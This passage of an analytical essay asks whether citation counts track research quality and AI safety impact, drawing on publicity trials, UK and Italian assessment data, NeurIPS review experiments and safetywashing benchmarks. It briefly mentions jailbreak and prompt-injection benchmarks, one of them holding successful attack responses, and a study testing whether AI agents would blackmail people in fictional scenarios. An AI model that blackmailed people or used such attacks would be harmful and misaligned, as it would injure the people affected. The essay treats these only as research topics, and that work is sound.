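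The particle physics figures may be somewhat too high. In astrophysics the study set aside papers whose authors' intentions were unclear, but in particle physics it counted everything after the first twenty minutes as accidental.

A follow-up, *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010), found that particle physics papers near the end of the list gained almost as much as those near the start. Visibility could explain this if some readers start from the bottom. But in one of the two areas, papers that came last because their authors submitted just before the deadline did even better, which visibility doesn't explain.

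### Randomised trials of tweeting papers

Journals can run randomised trials of publicity by choosing at random which papers to promote on social media. In the most striking trial, by Luc and colleagues, 13 Twitter accounts with a total of about 53,000 followers promoted half of 112 surgery papers. After a year, the tweeted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations each, compared with 0.7 for the controls.

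*Intention to Tweet* (Davis, 2020) questioned the result soon after the study was published, and an outside reanalysis found no citation benefit. Luc and colleagues stand by their study, but The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), a blog about academic publishing, reports that they would not share their data or say exactly when they had measured the papers' performance. A fourfold difference from a few tweets would be extraordinarily large compared with the arXiv results, and it seems unwise to rely on a finding that nobody outside can check.

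Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) ran a more careful test in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. Eleven scientists, who averaged 15,257 followers at the start, each took one life-science journal. Ten times, a coordinator drew five recent papers at random from each journal. The scientist tweeted about the first and left the other four as controls, for a total of 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

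In the five journals with download data, tweeted papers got 3.9 times as many downloads as controls on the day of the tweet. After three years their Altmetric scores were 81% higher. Citations were 7% higher in one database (8.6 against 8.0) and 12% higher in another (13.4 against 12.0), and both differences could easily be due to chance.

The trial by Branch and colleagues was too small to support their conclusion that the scientific literature appears resilient to attention gaming on social media. By their own estimate, detecting a 12% effect would have required at least 330 tweeted papers, and detecting a 7% effect would have required 770. Working back from their p-values shows that the data are compatible with anything from a 10–15% loss of citations to a gain of about a third. The trial therefore rules out a doubling of citations but provides little evidence on whether tweets add 10%.

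A gain of about that size is plausible. Each tweet brought an average of 18 clicks through to the paper, and Haque and Ginsparg mention an estimate from astronomy of about twenty reads per citation. At that rate, 18 clicks would lead to roughly one extra citation, and the observed differences were 0.6 and 1.4 citations. This is only a rough check, since about half the followers of large science accounts are members of the public, who don't write papers.

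Two other trials also found no gain in citations. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* tested a single post from a journal's own account, and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* tested the promotion of 162 articles. The table adds three earlier trials that Branch and colleagues summarise.

| Trial | Papers | Promotion | Citations of promoted papers, compared with controls |
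| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public health journal | 130 | Blog, Facebook and Twitter, with few followers | 13% higher after two years (not significant) |
| Cardiology journals | 694 | Twitter, plus a day of free access | 12% higher (significance disputed) |
| Luc and colleagues | 112 | Tweets from 13 accounts | Rise of 3.1 against 0.7 after one year (disputed) |
| Headache journal | 48 | Press releases, graphics, news and social media | 11–19% higher after two years, depending on the database |
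| Branch and colleagues | 550 | One tweet from a well-followed scientist | 7–12% higher after three years (not significant) |
| Neurosurgery journal | 177 | One post from the journal's account | 25% lower after two years (not significant) |
| 162-article trial | 162 | Twitter | Same median, one citation, after about a year |

A few highly cited papers can swing the average in a trial as small as the neurosurgery one, and its data are compatible with a gain of up to about 17%, so it doesn't show that posting about a paper reduces its citations. Without the disputed surgery trial, the results fit an effect between zero and 20%.

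Promotion had a much bigger effect on attention metrics. In the headache trial, the promoted papers had an average Altmetric score of 55.6, compared with 8.1 for the controls. In the 162-article trial, the median was 4 for promoted papers and 1 for controls. A high attention score may therefore result mostly from good publicity.

### Machine learning papers and two prominent accounts

The trials covered medicine and the life sciences, where researchers may depend less on social media to find papers than they do in machine learning. *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied two people known for sharing new machine learning preprints on Twitter, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. Papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for similar papers AK did not share. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

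The study paired each shared paper with an unshared one from the same venue and year, on a similar topic and with a similar number of authors of similar standing. This left 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki. To check quality, Weissburg and colleagues compared peer reviewers' scores for the 939 pairs that had them and found no significant difference.

Matching like this is weaker than randomisation because it can only balance what the researchers measured, while randomisation also balances everything else, apart from chance differences. AK and Komatsuzaki chose papers that looked interesting to them, and whatever made those papers interesting may also have attracted citations. For example, a paper might have introduced a useful new model or come from a famous laboratory, and the study didn't match on either. It also didn't match on preprint date, so some of the shared papers may have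 had longer to collect citations.

Weissburg and colleagues tried to correct for hidden differences between papers by using review scores as a negative control, an outcome that those differences should affect but the tweets should not. They subtracted any gap in review scores from the gap in citations. The estimated effect shrank but stayed clearly above zero. This correction removes all the bias only if whatever makes a paper attractive raises its review scores as much as its citations. That seems unlikely, since reviewers may give an ordinary score to a paper whose software thousands of people go on to use.

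The study also concludes that sharing helps least at the top of the citation range, but this depends on whether the difference is measured in absolute or relative terms. Before the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than controls to be in the upper half for citations, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. If the cut-offs came from both groups combined, about 14.5% of shared papers and 5.5% of controls were in the top tenth, which is a larger relative difference than in the upper half.

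Some of the gap might come from selection, as it appears to on arXiv. Astrophysics papers listed first there had 83% more citations than those lower down, but papers listed first by accident had only 44% more. If selection accounted for a similar share here, AK's 71% advantage would fall to about 40%. This is a guess, but the raw figures are best read as upper limits.

### How much inequality publicity could explain

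One tweet from a scientist with many followers probably adds less than 20% to a paper's citations. Displaying the paper prominently to researchers in its field can plausibly add 40–70%. Major news coverage may add about as much, though the evidence for that is thinner.

These effects are small compared with the differences between papers. With the spread of citations that Traag reports for a single field and year, a paper at the 99th percentile has about 14 times as many citations as the median paper. If a random half of all papers got 70% more citations, that boost would account for only about 5% of the variance in log citations.

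Repeated boosts could have a much larger effect, since five successive boosts of 70% multiply a paper's citations by 14. Popularity could produce such a series if each success brought more exposure, and Music Lab shows that this can happen. If citations are lognormal with the spread just described, their Gini coefficient would be about 0.58. In Music Lab's second version, seeing other people's choices raised the coefficient from 0.19 to about 0.50. But those visitors had little information beyond a ranked list of unfamiliar names and listened to fewer than four songs each, whereas researchers usually know more about what they cite.

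The arXiv data suggest that an early lead lasts in real research but does not always grow. In astrophysics, accidental first place raised early downloads by 53% and citations years later by 44%. The increases were 44% and 38% in one area of particle physics, and 46% and 71% in the other, the only field of the three where the lead grew.

Publicity alone probably can't produce the inequality seen in citations, but it can easily decide which of several comparable papers is cited most. If one paper has twice the citations of another of the same age and topic, a funder should seriously consider that it may just have had better publicity. A tenfold gap would require repeated luck, a much larger audience or a real difference between the papers.

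## Citations compared with expert judgement and replication

Publicity can easily change which of two similar papers gets cited more, but citations might still be a fair guide to quality across a wide range of papers. One way to check is to have experts read and grade a large number of papers and compare the grades with the citation counts. This would be expensive, but some governments already pay for such grading to decide how much money each university gets.

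### Grades and citations in the UK

The UK has used expert panels to assess its universities' research since 1986. Under the current system, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), universities choose which papers, books and other outputs to submit. A panel of experts in each field rates each output from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world-leading). The 2014 round cost an estimated £246 million. Universities submitted 190,962 outputs in 36 fields, and about 22% got four stars.

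After that round, Wilsdon and colleagues examined whether metrics could replace the panels. *The Metric Tide* (2015) compared the stars with the citations of individual publications, adjusted for field, and found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4. It concluded that metrics should "support, not supplant, expert judgement".

Most earlier studies of UK assessments had found correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, and a few had found 0.9. In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, Traag and Waltman (2018) attribute much of the difference to the earlier studies comparing whole departments or universities, while *The Metric Tide* compared single publications. They then used the 2014 results to compare, for each university and field, the share of outputs awarded four stars with the share among the 10% most cited papers of their field and year. They counted citations only up to 2014,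 since the panels could not have seen later ones.

The table gives their results for some of the fields. The last column is the median amount by which a university's four-star share would have risen or fallen if citations had replaced the panel.

| Field | Correlation between four-star share and highly cited share | Median change in four-star share (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economics | 0.89 | 5.9 |
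| Physics | 0.86 | 2.8 |
| Clinical medicine | 0.86 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 0.83 | 4.3 |
| Biology | 0.69 | 9.0 |
| Politics | 0.52 | 5.8 |
| Computer science | 0.49 | 7.3 |
| Philosophy | 0.42 | 13.6 |
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 5.9 |
| Sociology | 0.27 | 4.8 |

In physics, citations would have given most universities nearly the same result as the panel, but Aberystwyth University would have had about three and a half times as many four-star publications as the panel gave it.

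Computer science is the closest of these fields to most AI safety research, and its citations matched the grades poorly. A typical change of 7.3 points is large when only 22% of the field's outputs got four stars. Part of the problem may be that the citation database covered just 61% of the computer science outputs, compared with 95% in physics, so Traag and Waltman were comparing grades for everything a department submitted with citations for only some of it. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the database included 85% of the mathematics outputs and the correlation there was even lower.

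The results also depend on which papers go into the comparison. An analysis by the publisher Elsevier found correlations of only about 0.3 in physics and clinical medicine. Traag and Waltman think the main reason is that Elsevier used all of each university's publications, while they used only the ones it had submitted. A funder who looks up an AI safety organisation's full publication list is closer to Elsevier's position.

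Selection can distort the correlation for single papers too. Universities submit what they think is their best work, which leaves out many weak papers that would also have had few citations. Suppose grades and citations have a correlation of 0.5 across all papers, and universities submit only the half that would get the highest grades. If both measures follow bell curves, the correlation among the submitted papers is 0.33. *The Metric Tide* could therefore understate how well citations separate good papers from bad ones in general, but be about right for papers that have already passed some filter.

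Some studies report much higher correlations because they compare totals instead of averages. Harzing found a correlation of 0.97 between universities' total citations and a measure of their total REF performance, but larger universities tend to have more of both. Traag and Waltman simulated two unrelated scores and found that multiplying both by the size of the institution can produce a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. In the real mathematics data, the correlation is 0.39 for shares and 0.96 for totals. Similarly, if the AI safety organisations with the most citations also have the most influence on some other measure, this may just be because they have the most staff.

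### Double grading in Italy

The Italian agency for research evaluation, ANVUR, went further than the UK and used reviewers' grades and metrics interchangeably in the same national assessment. To check that this was reasonable, it had a sample of journal articles graded both ways and measured the agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of articles on which the two methods agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 50% of articles and chance would produce 30%, kappa is 0.29. ANVUR used a weighted version, which gives partial credit for near misses.

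ANVUR described the overall agreement as "good" or "more than adequate". Baccini and De Nicolao (2015), in *Do they agree?*, argued the opposite from the same results. The kappas ranged from 0.09 to 0.42, which by the usual guidelines is unacceptable, poor or, in a few fields, at most fair. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) covers this experiment and a second one by the agency, and finds that agreement on individual articles was weak at best in every area of the hard sciences, engineering and life sciences.

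Labels like "fair" and "good" are only conventions, and we can't tell from a low kappa whether the metrics or the reviewers are at fault. Traag and Waltman cite another analysis of the Italian exercise, by Bertocchi and colleagues, as evidence that peer review is itself quite uncertain. If two reviewers often disagree, we shouldn't expect metrics to agree closely with either of them.

Even so, the critics seem to be right about how ANVUR used the grades. If metrics were more generous than reviewers in some field, a university would gain from having more of its articles graded by metrics, and submitting more articles would not remove this advantage. Baccini and De Nicolao make this point when they warn of systematic and unknown biases in the final results.

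The UK still relies on its panels. The next round's organisers, REF 2029 (2025), describe it as "a process of expert review" in guidance they finalised in November 2026. The round's results will inform how about £2 billion a year is allocated. Roberts (2026) reports in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* that citations have a limited role that varies by subject. The main panels for medicine and life sciences and for physical sciences, engineering and mathematics will both use citation data, though in different ways. Only one sub-panel in the social sciences will use it, and none in the arts and humanities.

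### Why averages agree better than single papers

In a simple model, citations can be a poor guide to single papers but a good guide to institutions. Suppose the average quality of papers has a standard deviation of 0.3 between institutions, and the quality of individual papers has a standard deviation of 1 within each institution. A paper's citations, on a suitable scale, equal its quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2.

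For single papers, the variance of quality is $0.3^2 + 1^2 = 1.09$, and the variance of citations is $1.09 + 2^2 = 5.09$. The correlation between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.09}{5.09}} \approx 0.46.$$

Now take the average of 100 papers from each institution. The variance within institutions and the noise both shrink by a factor of 100, but the differences between institutions stay the same. The correlation between average quality and average citations is

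$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 0.01}{0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04}} \approx 0.85.$$

This is close to the pattern in the UK, where the average submission contained 157 outputs in physics and 86 in computer science. *The Metric Tide* and the earlier studies can therefore both be right.

Averaging only works this well if the noise is independent from one paper to the next. But some errors affect all of an institution's papers in the same direction, for example because the institution is famous or specialises in a topic that many people work on. Suppose every paper from the same institution gets the same boost or penalty, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across institutions. The table shows how this changes the correlation.

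| Papers averaged per institution | Correlation with independent noise only | Correlation with an added shared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The shared error is very hard to detect in single papers because the random noise is much larger. Averaging across papers removes the noise but leaves the shared error, so citations never become a good guide, however many papers each institution has.

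The gain from averaging also depends on institutions differing in average quality. If they all had the same underlying average, the correlation would be 0.45 for any number of papers, even without the shared error, because averaging would shrink the real differences as fast as the noise.

### How well reviewers agree with each other

All of these comparisons treat the reviewers as the standard that citations should meet, which is questionable if reviewers can't agree among themselves. Traag and Waltman wanted to compare citations with a second, independent REF panel, but no such panel existed, so they simulated one. In their simulation, reviewers see a paper's true value multiplied by a random error, and the paper gets four stars if the result is above a threshold. They ran it once with small errors and once with large ones.

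In physics, citations agreed with the real grades about as well as a simulated second panel did, especially when the assumed errors were large. In clinical medicine and public health, citations did somewhat worse but came fairly close. The comparison depends on how large the errors really are, which Traag and Waltman had to guess. Two panels' assessments of papers from the same institution would correlate at about 0.91 on a log scale in the low-error version, but only 0.5 in the high-error version.

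Machine learning has better evidence on this point. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the review process for the leading conference NeurIPS, gave 10% of the submissions to two independent committees. Their successors repeated the experiment in 2021 and report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In both years, about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its reviews.

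How bad this is depends on the acceptance rate. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, choosing them by lottery would change three quarters of the list, so changing half of it is better than chance but far from reliable. If we assume that each committee's scores follow a bell curve and that papers above a cut-off get in, changing half the list implies a correlation of about 0.53 between the two committees' scores, which is close to Traag and Waltman's high-error version.

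We can use this figure to estimate how much reviewer noise lowers the correlation between citations and expert judgement. If two committees' verdicts correlate at 0.53, one committee's verdicts correlate at $\sqrt{0.53} \approx 0.73$ with the average verdict of a very large number of committees. Dividing the correlations in *The Metric Tide* by 0.73 raises them from 0.2–0.4 to 0.27–0.55. This correction is rough because it assumes that the grades in *The Metric Tide* are as reliable as those of machine learning reviewers. It suggests that reviewer noise explains some of the disagreement between citations and grades, but that citations would be an imperfect guide to a paper's quality even if the grades were perfectly consistent.

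Perfectly consistent grades may not make much sense, though. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 data, simulated the review process, and traced what had happened to 680 rejected papers, including how often other researchers had cited them. They conclude that the inconsistency arose because the reviewers' assessments were subjective. Two reviewers could both read a paper carefully and still disagree because one cares most about new ideas and the other about thorough experiments. In that case there isn't a single "quality" for citations to track. Traag similarly argues in favour of peer review that several reviewers who disagree can provide more useful comments than several who all say the same thing.

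Judging reviewers by whether the papers they accept later get more citations is unreliable, because publication in a prestigious journal can itself bring citations. Traag describes a study of the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie* that found its decisions predicted later citations, but the journal may have partly caused those citations. The same problem affects any comparison of accepted and rejected papers at NeurIPS.

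### Reputation can inflate the agreement

Random errors make citations and expert grades agree less than they should, while errors that reviewers share with the people who cite papers make the two agree more. Traag reports that comparisons of reviews with and without authors' names suggest that the reputation of authors and their institutions affects which papers get accepted. Reputation probably affects citations too, as the work on network position at AI conferences suggested.

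The resulting bias could be large. If reputation were unrelated to quality but had a correlation of 0.5 with both grades and citations, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.25 between grades and citations, which is within the range in *The Metric Tide*. This is an extreme case, since reputation presumably is related to quality. But it shows that a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 doesn't prove that citations are related to quality at all.

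Reviewers may also take citations into account when they grade papers. In some fields, the 2014 REF panels had citation data to inform their grades, and Traag and Waltman acknowledge that reviewers in other fields may have known roughly how well cited a paper was. This could explain some of the strong agreement in medicine and physics. Their data can't distinguish this from reviewers and citing researchers having independently recognised the same good work.

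Reviewer noise lowers the observed correlation and shared reputation raises it, so the true relationship between citations and quality could be stronger or weaker. Traag and Waltman note that, without an independent measure of quality, we cannot establish whether metrics or reviewers come closer to it.

### Replication as an outside check

A result replicates when other researchers repeat the study and get a similar result. Whether this happens depends much less on opinion or reputation. Replication covers only one aspect of quality, but an important one. Highly cited findings might be more reliable because more people have examined them and built on them, but they could also be less reliable.

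Suppose researchers test plausible hypotheses, half of which are true, and surprising ones, a tenth of which are true. Their experiments detect 80% of real effects and wrongly report an effect in 5% of cases where there isn't one. Out of 100 plausible hypotheses, they will get 40 correct positive results and 2.5 false ones, so about 6% of the positive results are false. Out of 100 surprising hypotheses, they will get 8 correct positive results and 4.5 false ones, so 36% are false.

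If researchers prefer to cite surprising results, highly cited findings could fail to replicate more often, even if all researchers were equally careful and none preferred false results. The effect would be weaker if people waited for a surprising result to hold up before citing it.

Citation counts are also slow to reflect errors. Traag notes that researchers tend to stop citing work that turns out to be incorrect, but that some keep citing retracted papers, apparently unaware of the retraction. Even if everyone stopped at once, an incorrect paper would keep its existing citations. A funder who wants to know whether a finding held up would do better to read the recent papers that cite it than to count them.

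Replication can establish that an AI safety method does what its inventors reported. This matters a lot because a developer who relies on a safeguard that doesn't work may be worse off than one who knows they have none.

### What carries over to AI safety

The REF panels graded the quality of research outputs and the NeurIPS reviewers chose papers for a conference, so neither group was judging whether research reduced risk from AI. Both could rate an original and rigorous paper highly even if the problem it addresses never comes up in practice. They could also give a low rating to a fairly routine test that could prevent an accident if developers run it and act on the results.

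The UK system assesses quality and practical effects separately. In REF 2029, research outputs count for 55% of the assessment, and another 25% depends on case studies in which universities describe the effects of their research outside academia. For this round, the funding bodies have dropped the requirement that the research behind a case study be at least two-star quality. Traag and Waltman, who are more sympathetic to metrics than Wilsdon and colleagues are, also think metrics cannot be used to evaluate these wider effects.

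The connection weakens at each step from citations to quality to risk reduction. If citations correlate at 0.5 with quality, quality correlates at 0.5 with risk reduction, and nothing else connects citations to risk reduction, then citations correlate with risk reduction at only 0.25. Under the earlier assumption of bell curves on a log scale, a paper at the 99th percentile for citations would then have a slightly under 4% chance of being in the top 1% for impact.

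The real correlation could be higher than 0.25, because well-known papers are easier for developers and officials to find, whatever their quality. It could also be lower, or even negative, if much of the highly cited work raises risk. We can't tell which from the UK and Italian data, because they don't cover what happened after other researchers cited a paper.

The advice to compare averages instead of single papers only partly applies to AI safety. Few AI safety organisations have close to 100 papers of similar age, so random noise will still affect their averages. Shared errors are probably also a bigger problem than in physics. The REF data adjust for topic by comparing each paper with others in one of about 4,000 narrow fields, but a simple average of an organisation's citations does not. Funders who want to use citations should at least adjust for topic and age before averaging them.

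## Citation patterns within AI safety research

AI safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall, according to *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of its data to the end of 2023. These figures are estimates, because a machine learning model identified the roughly 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 using a very broad definition of AI safety.

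The typical safety article may have no citation advantage. The whole gap could arise if the top 1% of safety articles each had 1,200 extra citations and the other 99% did no better than other AI articles.

### Company research and the edge of the field

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six leading American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these papers, 1,178 were on safety and reliability. They credited each institution for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the universities.

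For generative AI research as a whole, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22. OpenAI averaged 278 and Anthropic 131, while no university averaged more than 30. After accounting for topic, a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being in the top 1% by citations.

These totals depend heavily on a few papers. Strauss and colleagues note that OpenAI's main paper on training language models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from their data. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700. That one paper has more citations than all the generative AI papers credited to the University of California, Berkeley combined.

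A 2026 analysis covered 521 safety papers and blog posts, 465 of which had known author affiliations. Of those 465, 36.3% had at least one author from a frontier laboratory (a company building the most capable models), compared with 52.0% of the 98 that were highly cited. About 30% of the laboratories' contributions were therefore highly cited, compared with 16% of the others.

Some of this gap may come from companies doing different kinds of work. Among the 31 safety benchmarks in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, those with industry authors did not have significantly more citations per day than the others, but with so few benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

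The results also depend on who decides what counts as safety research. A commenter on Riedel and Deibel's database noted that it omitted a paper on image classifiers that had about four times as many citations as a similar paper it included, and that would have topped the list for 2019. The commenter thought the main difference was that the included paper had co-authors from DeepMind. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes the same habit as "safety by association", in which people tend to label work as safety research when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. If lists leave out highly cited papers by less well-connected authors, citations will look more concentrated in well-known laboratories than they are.

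### Prominent authors and working code

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* looked for characteristics that correlate with citations in every benchmark it could find on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination. The strongest result concerned the benchmark authors' h-index, which is the largest number $h$ such that a researcher has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each.

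For each of 31 benchmarks, the study took the highest h-index among its authors, whether or not that person was the first author or led the work. This h-index had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the benchmark's citation count. If we treat the benchmarks as a sample from a larger group, the correlation in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.86.

This does not prove that people cite benchmarks because of the famous names on them. Prominent researchers may also build better benchmarks, have more computing power, or choose problems that many other people are working on. Since the h-index is calculated from citations, an author who has always worked on popular topics will tend to have both a high h-index and a well-cited benchmark, even if nobody looks at the names. Large teams are also more likely to include at least one prominent person. The study cannot separate reputation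 from quality, a limitation stated in the paper.

The study measured one kind of quality by running automated checks of coding style and maintainability. The scores did not correlate significantly with citations or author prominence. This is slight evidence against the idea that prominent authors get more citations because they do more careful work. The evidence is only slight because tidy code matters much less than whether a benchmark tests something important.

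Two researchers spent over 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks' code. Benchmarks with runnable code had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code ($p = 0.004$). Only about three benchmarks had code that the researchers could not get to run, which is too few to show whether working code gets more citations than broken code.

A well-cited benchmark can also cause harm that doesn't show up in its citation count. The public files of one popular jailbreak benchmark contained 1,803 responses from successful attacks, and its code came with no guidance on responsible use. Someone who copies an attack from such a collection has no reason to cite the benchmark in a paper.

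### Highly cited work and capable models

The analysis of 521 contributions mainly examined how much safety research depends on advanced AI. The contributions were papers and posts from three annual reviews of technical safety research. A language model was able to score 477 of them from 1 to 4, according to what each one's central result required. The analysis then compared all the scored contributions with those in the top quarter for citations per year, which had at least 45.8.

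| Score | What the central result required | Share of all scored contributions | Share of the highly cited ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | No AI model, or only models well behind the best | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | Weaker models were enough, but more capable ones strengthened the work | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | The most capable models of the time | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Based on these shares, about 14% of the contributions that scored 1 or 2 were highly cited, compared with 29% of those that scored 3 and seven of the 13 that scored 4. Work that used capable models was more likely to be highly cited, but very little of the most cited work needed them.

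Highly cited contributions may have scored higher for several reasons. Results about current models may interest more people. Contributions from frontier laboratories scored higher and also got more citations, so the two patterns could have the same cause. Topic also matters, because evaluations and benchmarks typically scored 3, while all 43 theoretical contributions scored 1 or 2, and a new benchmark has many more potential users than a theorem. Another 112 of the 521 contributions had no matching citation record, so they could not count as highly cited but stayed in the comparison group. If many of them were theoretical blog posts, they would have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

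The scores are fairly rough. The analyst checked ten by hand, agreed with five, and differed by one level on the rest. All five disagreements were between a 2 and a 3, so the rarity of 4s seems more reliable than the exact number of 3s.

We can't tell from this analysis whether highly cited safety work advances capabilities, because a high score doesn't mean that a paper made AI more capable. One contribution with a high score of 3 tested whether AI agents would blackmail people in fictional scenarios. The test is more informative with capable models, but running it doesn't make them better at other tasks. Conversely, a paper that used small models to work out a more efficient design could score 2 and help every developer build a stronger system.

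### Citations from capabilities research

To learn whether citations track reductions in AI risk, we would have to look at who cites safety research and why. Many of a safety paper's citations could be capabilities-adjacent, meaning that they come from work aimed at making AI systems more capable or useful.

A rough estimate from ETO's averages is that at least 43% of citations to AI safety articles come from outside the field. This assumes that safety articles, which are about 2% of AI articles, also make 2% of all citations to AI research. Out of 100 AI articles, two are about safety, and they receive about 56 of the group's 1,600 citations. Safety articles would make only 32 of the 1,600. Even if all 32 went to the two safety articles, the other 24 would have to come from other work.

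The minimum share from outside the field falls to 14% if safety articles make 3% of the citations, which is possible because the field has been growing. But safety articles also cite plenty of ordinary AI research. If only half of their citations go to safety articles, the outside share is 57% under the 3% assumption and 71% under the earlier one. Most citations of safety research therefore probably come from outside it. Some of these come from subjects such as medicine and law, so not all are capabilities-adjacent.

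Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that a method that improves a model's safety score can also make the model more capable, which matters when judging whether the method reduces risk. They want researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities by measuring a method's effect on both and aiming to improve safety more than it would have improved anyway.

Citation counts tend to favour methods that improve both safety and capabilities. A language model classified papers from three machine learning conferences since 2019, identifying 2,328 safety papers and about 53,500 others. A method that interests only safety researchers, and that 5% of the safety papers cite, would get 116 citations. An equally useful method for safety that 1% of the other papers also cite would get about 650. The extra citations don't measure its value for safety, and the research in the papers that made them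 may have increased risk.

Some researchers reply that safety work has to advance capabilities, because the most serious problems only appear in advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that researchers can study many important problems without doing so, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. The finding that only 13 of 477 safety contributions needed the most capable models gives this answer some support. But that count leaves out unpublished work inside the laboratories, which is the work most likely to need them.

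The best-documented dispute about capabilities-adjacent citations concerns mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines two papers that drew on this research to design new kinds of language model. It concludes that these designs would probably not speed up AI much, but that they confirm that understanding models better can lead to better models. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 forum discussion, argues that research interpreting particular networks had produced very few capability gains by then, but suggests that this may only be because interpretability was not yet good enough to be useful for anything.

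By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits close study of attention (the mechanism by which language models relate words to each other) with numerous fundamental improvements. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of interpretability, since this essay counts informal analysis by people who were trying to improve models.

The forum discussion also suggests that the more useful interpretability tools become for safety, the more they are likely to help capabilities. If so, citations from capabilities researchers may be a sign that the tools work. But the balance between the two benefits varies across projects, so a funder would have to judge in each case whether the safety benefit is worth the added capability, rather than avoid every paper that capabilities researchers cite.

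### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Researchers have more data on the related question of whether benchmarks promoted as measures of safety mostly measure capability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested how easily popular benchmarks allow "safetywashing", their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They then calculated the weighted combination of test scores that best separates the models, known as the first principal component. This combination captured about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capabilities score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark, orienting all results so that higher meant safer.

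| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Rank correlation with capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
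| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track general capabilities. A developer could improve its results on these just by training a larger model.

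This argument is about counterfactual impact. A benchmark such as TruthfulQA may measure a desirable property, but if larger models will avoid misconceptions anyway, research on that problem makes less difference. Sycophancy and knowledge of weapons increased as models became more capable, so by the same reasoning, work on those problems makes more difference.

The "around half" figure depends on which benchmarks go into the study. QuALITY and GPQA, for example, are sets of hard questions that researchers use to test methods of supervising AI. Researchers can use them this way without believing that a high score on graduate-level science questions makes a model safe. The correlations show that a high score on these tests is poor evidence of safety, but not that the experiments using them are capabilities research.

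A more basic objection is that correlations across existing models depend on how companies happened to build them. Newer models are usually more capable and have often had more safety training, so that training could make a safety score rise with capability. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could change sign. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change, which seems right, since their results are best read as describing the models available in early 2024.

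The small number of models also makes the correlations imprecise. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.4, the study's cutoff for "low", is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), two measures of agent safety had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

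Wang and colleagues found that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks they examined, a model judges whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are unsafe. The rank correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when they averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they used accuracy on safe records alone. A worse problem is that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an official R-Judge score of 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 real models.

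*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including 39 safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly with each other. This may be because a label like "bias" covers several different things, so the weak correlations don't prove that any particular benchmark is invalid.

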